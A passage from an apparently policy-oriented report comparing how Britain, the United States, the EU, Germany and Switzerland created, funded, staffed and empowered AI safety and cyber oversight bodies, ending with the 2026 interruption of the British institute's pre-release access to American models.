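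Later governments gave the BSI more duties, including protecting federal networks and supervising the security of essential services. The 2026 AI law added the job of approving the organisations that certify biometric AI systems. The government estimated that the BSI would need 13 posts for its new AI duties. The BSI's role grew more easily at federal level than in relation to the states. In 2022 the interior ministry proposed making it the central cyber agency for both levels of government. This required a constitutional amendment, with two-thirds majorities in the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, and the plan was still unfinished when Scholz's coalition collapsed.

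Switzerland turned its National Cyber Security Centre, then part of the finance department, into a federal office without a new act. The Federal Council, the national executive, decided on the change in May 2022 but did not choose a department for the office until December, when it settled on defence. The Federal Office for Cybersecurity opened on 1 January 2024, about 19 months after the first decision. Swiss law lets the Federal Council organise the administration by ordinance, so a four-party government could make the change much as a British prime minister could, provided a majority of its members agreed.

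In Switzerland, establishing power over companies took longer than setting up the office that receives their cyberattack reports. The Federal Council began consulting in January 2022 on requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Parliament passed the requirement in September 2023, and it took effect in April 2025, 15 months after the office opened.

Swiss plans for AI are at an earlier stage. In February 2025 the Federal Council decided against a general law like the EU's. It plans to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, change existing laws where necessary and rely on sector regulators for much of the work. It asked for a draft bill for consultation by the end of 2026. The convention obliges its members to have an effective way of overseeing compliance, but Switzerland can use existing bodies for this. Any new law must pass both chambers and may face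 a referendum, so new legal powers are unlikely before 2028. In the meantime, the Federal Council could open an AI testing unit by ordinance, as it did with the cyber office.

### Does slow agreement reduce later resistance?

Defenders of consensus government often accept that it decides slowly but argue that it makes up the time later. Lijphart, for example, argues that policies with broad support are easier to carry out and more likely to stay on course. The AI Act gives this claim little support so far. Member states approved its text unanimously in February 2024, yet two years later most had no contact point on the Commission's list. Few openly opposed the act, but the ministers who had agreed to it in Brussels still had to settle at home who would do the work and pay for it.

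In Brussels, too, the argument about the rules continued after agreement. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus 15 months after the act entered into force, before the high-risk requirements applied. Other critics wanted more enforcement. Days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, pointed out that its evaluation unit was small. By October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

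Germany's long negotiations did not produce wide agreement. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) records that only the two governing parties supported the bill in the lead committee. The far-right AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained. When the law reached the Bundesrat, a text recommended to the chamber (2026) criticised it for leaving too much supervision to the states. *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, from the industry association Bitkom, welcomed the law but warned that the 16 states might apply it differently.

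The BSI and the Swiss cyber office fit the claim better, since politicians have mostly argued about what to add to them. But the British AI institute, which ministers created in a few months, also met little open resistance afterward, probably because it could not compel companies to do anything. A fair test would compare bodies with similar powers over companies, but AI still has too few of these to support a firm conclusion.

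The Bundestag's digital committee added a federal-state committee on AI to the German law to coordinate the authorities. It also required the government to review the whole arrangement twice, which should provide some evidence of how well it works. The first review, due within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, must examine how well the authorities work together. The second, due by July 2029, must also examine whether they have enough money and staff.

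## Getting the money

Opening a new body and paying for it are separate decisions, and different people often make them. A British minister can usually fund a small AI unit from a department's existing budget. An American cabinet secretary can do the same for a few months, but a steady budget requires Congress's approval every year. The European Commission can reassign existing staff, but it works within spending limits that last seven years.

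### Britain: a small share of a large budget

The Treasury agrees budgets with British departments in spending reviews, which set limits for several years at a time. The 2025 review fixed day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets, which include research, up to 2029–30. The government then asks Parliament each year to approve the money through documents called supply estimates. Parliament votes on a few large totals per department, not on individual programmes.

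For 2026–27, DSIT (2026) asked for £918 million of day-to-day spending and £15.2 billion of capital. The AI Security Institute's planned £60 million is less than half a percent of the total. That figure appears only in a table of background information, which the department does not treat as a firm commitment. MPs had no separate vote on the institute's money, and ministers can change the amount during the year.

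A department this large can often fund a new team from its existing budget. The National Audit Office (2025) reports that DSIT spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25, over seven times what the AI taskforce initially received. Some of that money was probably tied to other purposes, since the Treasury ring-fences certain items, but a minister who needed a few million pounds would still have had many possible sources.

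Parliament approves the main estimates in the summer, after the financial year has begun, so it votes an advance beforehand to keep departments running. If a department urgently needs more cash than Parliament has approved, the Treasury can lend it money from the Contingencies Fund, and the department repays the loan after Parliament votes the money. The law normally caps the fund at 2 percent of the previous year's approved spending. If the new service needs an act of its own, the Treasury normally makes the department wait for the loan until the bill has passed its second reading in the Commons, which makes the fund more useful to a testing unit than to a future regulator.

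The 1932 concordat's preference for specific statutory authority is a looser limit. Treasury guidance makes an exception for services that last no more than two years or cost less than about £2 million a year. The AI institute had existed for three years by November 2026 and costs far more than £2 million a year, so it does not qualify. However, it probably has the authority it needs, because the Science and Technology Act 1965 lets ministers pay for scientific research and the institute's budget counts as research spending. An office that licensed AI models would struggle to rely on the same act.

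### The United States: permission first, money second

Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. An authorization act permits the programme and often names a sum, and a separate appropriation act provides the money. Different committees write the two acts, and the appropriators can provide less than the authorized sum or nothing. They can also fund work that has no authorization of its own. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed again, has received money since fiscal 2024 without a founding statute, because NIST's general powers cover its work.

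In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to put CAISI into law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the lower figure to House rules, which stop members from exceeding a ceiling that the Appropriations Committee sets, then $20 million.

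Hardly anyone in this debate wanted CAISI to stay small. The Science Committee's chairman favoured giving it more than $20 million, and the committee's senior Democrat would have voted for $100 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also thought CAISI could use more resources. However, these three officials do not write the spending bill.

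A department can move only some of the money Congress provides. Recent spending acts have required the Commerce Department to give the appropriations committees 15 days' notice before it starts a new programme, or before it moves more than $500,000 or 10 percent of a programme's money, whichever is less. The department also needs permission in law to move money between accounts. Committees can make these limits quite detailed. For the 2027 health bill, for example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* treats any item with a dollar figure in an act or committee report as a separate programme. If a commerce secretary wanted to double CAISI's budget with money from elsewhere in NIST, the committees would hear about it first and could object.

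The wording of the appropriation also affects how much money is guaranteed. Federal Budget IQ, a budget analysis service, quotes the direction for fiscal 2026 as "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI. The direction therefore sets a minimum for AI research but none for CAISI.

If Congress has not passed the spending bills by the start of the fiscal year on 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which funds the government at about the previous year's rate. These resolutions normally bar departments from starting activities that had no money the year before. A new agency could therefore exist in law but have nothing to spend, while a new team that carries on its host's existing work can usually operate. Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during a continuing resolution, so it helped that NIST already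 had money for AI research. Congress first set aside money for the institute in March 2024.

Congress did not finish its budget on time for fiscal 2025, 2026 or 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* records that a continuing resolution covered all of fiscal 2025. The act for 2026 did not become law until January 2026, after a 43-day government shutdown in the autumn. For 2027, a House committee approved its Commerce bill in May, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its version until 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the current resolution expires on 11 December and that funding levels are still unsettled. At the 2026 rate, CAISI's share for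 the period covered by the resolution is about $2 million.

### The EU: seven-year limits and a fixed number of posts

The EU's multiannual financial framework, which currently covers 2021 to 2027, sets limits on its spending. Every member state has to agree to the framework, and the European Parliament has to consent. Within those limits, the Council and the Parliament agree a budget each year. If they haven't agreed one by the start of the year, the EU can spend up to one-twelfth of the previous year's budget each month. Like an American continuing resolution, this favours existing work over new projects.

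The annual budget also fixes the number of permanent and temporary posts in each institution. The Commission can redeploy posts between its own departments, so it could begin staffing the AI Office without asking for more. But the director of a team that loses a post may resist. The Commission can also hire contract staff, who don't count towards the fixed number, if it has money to pay them. An autonomous agency has its own list of posts, which the Council and the Parliament must approve.

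Redeployment can involve large sums. When the Commission created HERA, its health emergency department, it planned to spend €6 billion through it by 2027, mostly from existing health, research and civil protection programmes. The AI Office is much smaller. Its cost is harder to determine, and to compare directly with the British institute's £60 million, because the Commission pays the office's staff from its administrative budget but funds much of the technical work through programmes such as Digital Europe.

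National budgets in consensus systems can stall when a governing coalition breaks up. Scholz's coalition collapsed before the Bundestag had passed the 2025 budget, which did not take effect until autumn of that year. Until then, the German constitution let ministers pay for existing institutions and legal obligations but left little room for new projects. Merz's new digital ministry spent its first months under these restrictions.

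### What the British and American institutes receive

The British taskforce's £100 million was start-up money, not an annual budget. The 2025 spending review then gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The £60 million for 2026–27 is a quarter of that, which is consistent with an even split over the four years of the capital settlement. It is £9 million, or 13 percent, less than the year before.

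Ministers changed course within months. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute that October. If the government spent this evenly from 2027–28 to 2029–30, the institute would have about £100 million a year. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the same package included £40 million for a planned National Agentic Security Unit, which would detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls.

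CAISI received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. A government loan, spread over two years, brought its 2026 funding to about $15 million. For 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress for $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). It also asked to cut total funding for NIST, which houses CAISI, from $1,847 million to $854 million. About two-thirds of that cut comes from dropping one-off projects that members of Congress had added, but NIST's other research would shrink too. CAISI could end up with more testers but less support from NIST.

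Published comparisons of the two institutes differ mainly because they use different American totals. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, the British £60 million is worth about $80 million, so the one-eighth ratio fits an American budget of $10 million. Transformer includes the loan and gets a ratio of almost six. In February 2026 a software industry association claimed a tenfold gap in a statement included in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office. That slightly overstates the gap even for the previous year, when the British budget was larger and about nine times the American appropriation.

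### How many specialists each budget could pay for

As a rough estimate, suppose a technical specialist costs $300,000 a year to employ, with $200,000 going to salary and $100,000 to pension, taxes, office space and support staff. Suppose each specialist also needs $170,000 of computing a year, enough to rent eight AI chips all year at $2.40 per chip per hour. The total of $470,000 is close to the figure in the American budget request, which would add $16 million and 34 posts, or about $472,000 a post.

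Some work, such as retraining a model to see whether its safeguards survive, needs much more computing. The last column therefore includes $700,000 of computing per specialist, which brings the total cost of each to $1 million. The number of specialists is the budget divided by the cost per specialist, rounded down.

| Annual budget | US dollars | Specialists at $470,000 each | Specialists at $1 million each |
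|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, appropriation for 2026 | 10 million | 21 | 10 |
| CAISI, 2026 with the loan | 15 million | 31 | 15 |
| CAISI, sum in the House bill | 20 million | 42 | 20 |
| CAISI, request for 2027 | 27 million | 57 | 27 |
| CAISI, Obernolte's proposal | 100 million | 212 | 100 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026–27 | 80.5 million | 171 | 80 |

The taskforce's original £100 million would have paid for about 285 specialists for one year, or 95 for three years. Under the lower cost assumption, the European Commission's 36-person evaluation unit would cost about $17 million a year, which is more than CAISI had in 2026 even with its loan.

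These are upper limits, because no institute spends all its money on its own specialists. The British one also pays outside researchers. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes a programme of grants worth up to £200,000 each. The programme's total of £5 million would cover the cost of 14 specialists. But the institute can use public supercomputers funded from a separate budget, and developers sometimes give testers free access to their models.

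Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding but just over three times its staff. So it has nearly twice as much money per employee, some of which presumably goes on computing and grants. CAISI has less to spend on either. With about 21 specialists, an institute could test a few models a year in depth, but it would struggle to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control at once for every major release.

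### Money that may not last

CAISI's loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computer systems. The loan does not permanently raise CAISI's budget, and agencies normally have to repay such loans within five years. If CAISI had to repay all $10 million in five equal annual payments, it would lose $2 million a year. With its appropriation still at $10 million, it could then afford 17 specialists at the lower cost, compared with 31 while the loan lasted. The repayment terms may be more generous, but a centre that hires permanent staff with borrowed money will need a larger appropriation to keep them.

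Authorised sums can also mislead because they look like budgets in press releases. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion. If CAISI received the same share of the $20 million in the House bill, it would get less than $12 million. Obernolte's $100 million is further from being funded because it is not in the bill.

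Agencies find it hard to plan when Congress funds them one year at a time. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft Commerce bill (2026) would give the International Trade Administration $590 million for 2027 but let it carry only $102 million into the following year. NIST's research money has usually had no expiry date, so CAISI is less likely to lose what it doesn't spend. But CAISI still cannot count on the next year's money, so it is risky to sign a long computing contract or promise someone a three-year job.

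The British institute can plan further ahead, although its settlement is not a legal entitlement and ministers can revise it. The October top-up shows how quickly they can add money, and they could withdraw it just as quickly. The department that held the institute's budget no longer exists, so its new host, the Cabinet Office, will have to defend the remaining years of funding at the next spending review, where they will compete with programmes the Cabinet Office has run for much longer.

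## Hiring technical staff

A government may need only one decision to create an oversight body, but it has to approve each hire separately, in several stages. The British AI institute took about two years to build a technical team of 90. The EU AI Office took about as long to reach its planned size of 140, and most of its staff do not test models. Much of the delay comes from civil service rules on pay, competition and nationality, which a country can change without amending its constitution.

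### From vacancy to first day at work

A public employer first describes the job and gives it a grade, which fixes the pay range. If the range is too low for an AI specialist, the manager needs approval to pay more. Most civil services then require an open competition, in which the employer advertises the job and judges every applicant against the same criteria. The successful candidate goes through security vetting and a check for conflicts of interest, such as shares in an AI company, and may have to serve a notice period in their current job. Once hired to test AI models, they can do little without computing power and access to the models.

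There are good reasons for these steps. Open competition, for example, makes it harder for ministers to give jobs to their friends. But the steps can take months in total, whereas the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) gives one week as the normal time from application to starting work in the AI industry.

A slow employer also loses candidates. Suppose that each week, a waiting applicant has a 5 percent chance of taking another job. After one week, 95 percent of applicants are still available, but after 26 weeks only 26 percent are. To fill 20 posts, an employer that hires within a week would have to select about 21 suitable people, while one that takes 26 weeks would have to select about 76, which may be more than a field this small has.

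### Britain's exceptions on competition and pay

British law requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, allow exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. In 2024 the AI institute asked for an exception, and its department argued that the team had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills.

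The result was a trial of "class approvals". A department normally needs the Civil Service Commission's consent for each senior appointment without open competition. A class approval gives consent for several such appointments before the department has identified the candidates, as long as it keeps to agreed conditions. The institute still had to hold technical and behavioural interviews and report whom it had hired. The Commission started with a small number of posts, allowed more as the institute's reporting improved, and later offered class approvals to other organisations.

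The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 of these appointments at the institute between April and October 2025. They include a head of testing, a chief information security officer and several software engineers, all at a grade or salary normally given to a director in a government department. All 15 were temporary and approved for 24 months. The institute filled the posts quickly, but in 2027 it will have to find a way to keep these people or replace them.

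The institute also pays more than the civil service usually does. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advert for a research job with a deadline in September 2026, lists salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 for most recruits, outside the normal pay framework for digital specialists. Each salary combines a standard base with a technical allowance, which at the top level are £74,605 and £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base, so at that level it is worth about £21,600 a year instead of the £42,000 it would be on the full salary.

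The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. But security clearance usually requires recent residence in Britain, at least two years for the lower levels and ten for the highest. Some jobs need no clearance, so a newcomer can often begin with unclassified work. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* notes, however, that vetting can stop experts from sharing what they know in classified settings.

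When Ian Hogarth took over the taskforce in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one frontier AI researcher. The taskforce borrowed people to get started. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping a post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped for about six months. The department also announced secondments from a non-profit and partnerships with outside testing organisations. The prime minister's data science team helped provide computing power.

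The taskforce first measured its growth in years of experience with frontier AI. The AI Safety Institute recorded a rise from 3 years in June 2023 to over 50 in September and 150 by the end of October. This measure makes the team look larger than it was, because one veteran can add ten years. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported a headcount of 23 technical researchers in February 2024, with 168 years of experience between them, and a target of 50 to 60 researchers by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the headcount at over 30 in May.

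By August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In October 2026 the AI minister referred to "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). That figure is a minimum, but it suggests that growth in technical staff has slowed. By November the institute's careers page listed no open technical jobs. It also described Gal and Geoffrey Irving, who had joined from Google DeepMind in 2024, as former leaders.

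### American hiring powers and the 2025 dismissals

American agencies can also hire outside the ordinary competitive process. In December 2023 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, authorised "direct hire" for AI jobs across the government. An agency still has to advertise the job, but it can appoint a qualified applicant without ranking all the applicants. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, agencies can also borrow people from universities, non-profits and state governments for up to four years, and the home employer can keep paying them. AI companies cannot lend staff this way. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher arrangements as another route.

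Pay is harder to change. Federal law caps most specialists' salaries at just under $200,000. Even with its special allowance, the British institute's top salary is worth about $195,000, roughly the American ceiling. However, the American centre has an office in San Francisco, where it competes for staff with the companies' headquarters. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* (the centre adopted this acronym in 2026), the centre also requires US citizenship, which excludes many foreign researchers who already work for American AI companies.

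In February 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to dismiss employees who were still on probation. Probation usually lasts one or two years, during which employees have few rights of appeal. Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 people, including staff at the AI Safety Institute, but in March NIST dismissed about 70 people across the whole organisation. Courts ordered the Commerce Department and other agencies to reinstate dismissed workers, but higher courts suspended those orders in April.

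Most of a new body's staff are recent hires, so this kind of cut could remove nearly everyone at a one-year-old institute but only the newest members of an old laboratory. The threat of cuts probably also made recruitment harder, since job security is one of the few advantages a government has over an AI company.

NIST's careers page does not give a headcount for the centre, and outside estimates are rough. According to the February 2026 industry statement from Senator Young's office, the British institute had ten times as many staff, which implies about 25 at the centre if the British total was still about 250. The statement slightly overstated the funding gap, so the centre may have had more than 25 staff.

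At the end of September 2026, none of the centre's six teams was hiring. ABC News reported in November that the centre had also lost staff and had no permanent leader. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes solving these problems with a separate laboratory that the Commerce Department would sponsor. Such laboratories employ their own staff, so they can pay more than the federal scale allows.

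### Contracts, citizenship and delay in the EU

To reach its planned staff of 140, the EU AI Office had to recruit 80 people to join 60 who already worked for the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?*. Permanent officials usually enter through long general competitions, so a new office depends heavily on two kinds of fixed-term staff. Temporary agents fill posts in the annual budget and are on the same pay scale as officials. Contract agents, who do not count towards those posts, are on a lower scale.

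The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 contract jobs enforcing the AI Act during 2027. The jobs are for technology specialists, lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and register in a central database. When a job becomes vacant, the office searches for the best matches and may invite them to a multiple-choice test and an interview. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. The Commission can postpone or stop the recruitment if the 2027 budget or the next seven-year spending framework falls short.

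The office invited applications from technology specialists in March 2024 and was still recruiting from that call in December, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Transformer reports that some candidates took other jobs while they waited, and that at least two of the office's staff left for the British institute in 2025. Advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, although EU staff pay little tax. The top job in the AI safety unit stayed vacant for more than a year before MLex reported that Matthieu Delescluse, who had worked on digital policy for two decades, would fill it.

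The citizenship rule shrinks the pool of candidates, and many European AI experts have moved to the United States or London. Transformer also describes political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. The EU's staff rules call for recruitment on the broadest possible geographical basis but do not reserve posts for any country.

An opinion piece in European Business Review put the office at around 85 staff in early 2025, with only about 30 working on the AI Act. data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* gives more than 100 by mid-2025. The European Commission's *European AI Office* gives more than 125, but that figure was already circulating in autumn 2025. More recently, Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as giving a total of more than 140. Over 40 were in the AI safety unit, and most of them had technical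 backgrounds.

The office also promotes AI in areas such as robotics and health, so its safety unit is the closest match for the British institute's technical team, which has more than twice as many people. In July 2026 the Commission was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). The German MEP Axel Voss had argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200.

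### How the cyber agencies recruit

Britain's NCSC and America's CISA both inherited experienced staff but have recruited new specialists in different ways. The open competition rules in the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 do not apply to GCHQ, the NCSC's parent, so the centre does not need the Civil Service Commission's exceptions. Companies also lend it employees part-time, while continuing to pay them, through a scheme called Industry 100. GCHQ's strict vetting is a bigger obstacle to joining permanently.

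CISA can use a special pay system. In 2014 Congress let CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, set its own hiring and pay rules for cyber specialists, including salaries above the usual federal ceiling. The department did not open the system until November 2021. Vetting slows CISA's recruitment too. In September 2026 the agency had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance while it was trying to rebuild after cuts the year before (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

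### Civil service law and the constitution

After Congress approved better pay for CISA, the Department of Homeland Security spent nearly seven years designing the pay system, a delay that had little to do with the separation of powers. Most other obstacles to hiring AI specialists also come from ordinary laws and policies, and some officials can relax them without a new law.

| Obstacle | Where the rule comes from | Who can relax it |
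|---|---|---|
| Open competition in Britain | Act of Parliament | Civil Service Commission |
| Residence requirements for British vetting | Government policy | Ministers |
| Competitive hiring in the United States | Federal statute | Office of Personnel Management, for jobs that are hard to fill |
| American pay ceiling | Federal statute | Congress |
| American citizenship requirement | Executive order and spending laws | President and Congress |
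| EU citizenship requirement | EU staff regulations | Commission for individuals, Parliament and Council for everyone |

The constitution still affects how hard it is to change the rules. A British government with a majority can amend civil service law fairly easily, while raising the American pay ceiling takes an act of Congress and changing the EU's staff regulations takes a new EU law. But the British institute got its exceptions without a new law, because a regulator could grant them under an act that was already 14 years old. A presidential or consensus country could give a similar regulator the same power.

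The presidential system did not prevent quick hiring at the start, since the American institute found its head of AI safety about ten weeks after announcing its leadership. The system mattered more in 2025, when the president's control over the executive branch made it possible to order dismissals across many agencies at once, though civil service law still determined who was easiest to dismiss.

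### Recruiting from the companies under test

The quickest way to hire people who understand the largest models is to recruit from the companies that build them. The AI Security Institute has drawn leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as from GCHQ and universities. Former company staff know how developers train and test models, so they are more likely to notice when a developer has left something out. But they may own shares in their old employer, have friends there or hope to go back. Short contracts make these conflicts of interest worse, because a tester near the end of a two-year contract may be applying for a job at the company whose model they are testing.

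Governments have rules on conflicts of interest among their staff. British civil servants must declare theirs, and their department can impose conditions or a waiting period on jobs they take after leaving. Britain's AI taskforce promised in 2023 that these rules would cover all its appointments. In the United States, it is a crime for federal employees to take part in official decisions that affect their own financial interests, unless they have a waiver or an exemption. For two years after leaving, EU staff must tell the Commission about any new job, and it can forbid jobs that conflict with its interests.

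The usual remedy for conflicts of interest is to keep staff off cases involving a former employer, but small teams can struggle to do this. Suppose an institute has four specialists in cyberattacks and two came from the same company. If those two cannot test that company's models, the institute loses half its cyber team for what may be its most important test of the year. Hiring more academics would help, although some also receive money from AI companies.

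More disclosure would take little effort. The Civil Service Commission already publishes the names and job titles of senior staff the institute recruits under class approvals, but not their former employers or financial interests. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the institute has kept recruits with conflicts of interest away from the relevant tests.

Hiring from AI companies seems worth the risk for an institute that only tests and advises, provided that it discloses its staff's interests in those companies and other experts can check its published results. A regulator that can fine companies needs stricter rules, because a biased decision could do more damage. Barring former company staff would remove only part of the risk of bias, because the British institute still depends on the companies' goodwill for access to their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI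 Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

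## Obtaining power over companies

Britain's AI institute opened more than three months before the EU AI Office and hired technical staff much faster, but the EU is ahead on the fifth milestone, compulsory power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models and fine them if they refuse. The British institute and its American counterpart still rely on companies to provide information voluntarily.

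The EU was the first to gain compulsory powers over AI companies, mainly because it started earlier. Such powers nearly always require a law, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before Britain set up its AI Safety Institute. The Commission could not use the resulting powers until more than five years after the proposal. A British government with a secure majority could have passed a law much faster, and Britain has had such a government since July 2024.

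### The AI bill that Britain postponed

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In its first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned laws, the Labour government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) calls this version somewhat more tentative.

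That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he expected to legislate within a year. He wanted to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and give the institute more independence from ministers. In 2025 the government postponed the bill, partly because it wanted a broader one that also covered copyright. That July an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. Clark (2025), a junior minister, made no commitment in the reply, *AI Security Institute*, and wrote that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". That approach lets a financial regulator examine how a bank uses a model, but it gives nobody the right to test the model before its developer releases it.

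The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not mention an AI bill. Ministers had become less keen on one. They were courting investment from AI companies, and from January 2025 they also had to deal with an American president who opposed binding safety rules for developers. Formal veto players cannot explain the omission, since Labour had won more than 400 of the 650 seats in the Commons, and by convention the Lords does not block a bill that the governing party promised in its manifesto.

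### A clause in the Cyber Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill gave ministers another chance to obtain power over companies. It strengthens the security duties of organisations that provide essential services, such as energy, health care and drinking water. The bill had reached the Lords by 17 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page, so adding a clause to it would be much quicker than starting a new bill.

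On 12 October, the AI minister told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI risks. One idea was to have organisations report near misses as well as incidents. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October.

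Accounts of the amendment differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a fairly modest measure to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith's (2026) opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much broader one, under which the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. The bill could reach a foreign developer through its customers. If a British energy company relied on a model, the developer could count as one of its critical suppliers.

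Both accounts could be accurate, because a clause can give ministers wide powers that they intend to use narrowly. Telecompaper reports that the government will consult industry and set out the details in secondary legislation, meaning rules that ministers make under an act. The clause would therefore not give anyone a usable power on the day the bill became law. Parliament can usually reject secondary legislation but not amend it.

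It is also uncertain who would use the power. Smith expects ministers to decide on penalties. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), from the bill's committee stage in the Lords, includes an amendment by the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones that refers to a proposed clause on standards, inspection and enforcement powers for the AI Security Institute. But the institute is part of the Cabinet Office and has no separate legal existence, so Parliament would have to either give the powers to a minister, who could let the institute's staff use them, or first turn the institute into a statutory body.

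Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine such a broad clause, and expected 26 October to be the only real opportunity. The Commons must agree to anything the Lords adds to the bill, but MPs usually debate such changes briefly. Some peers were already concerned about how much the bill left to ministers. Another of Clement-Jones's amendments would stop ministers from using regulations to change the rules for consulting on a code of practice and putting it before Parliament.

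A separate set of amendments would give ministers power over AI companies' customers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that a senior minister could, on national security grounds, order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier or to remove equipment they had already installed. The minister would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order. These powers could keep a dangerous model out of British power stations, but they would not help the institute examine it.

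The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that Britain still had no legal framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models, require incident reports or halt a release.

### Seventeen days without access

The British institute's dependence on goodwill became obvious on 24 September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. An American official told Politico that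 the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and limited it to a group of American organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to widen access to other partners, including foreign ones. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

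On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision, so developers could again share models with Britain before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the loss of access at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer, because by the time of Politico's report Anthropic had already declined to submit a model for the second time in a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

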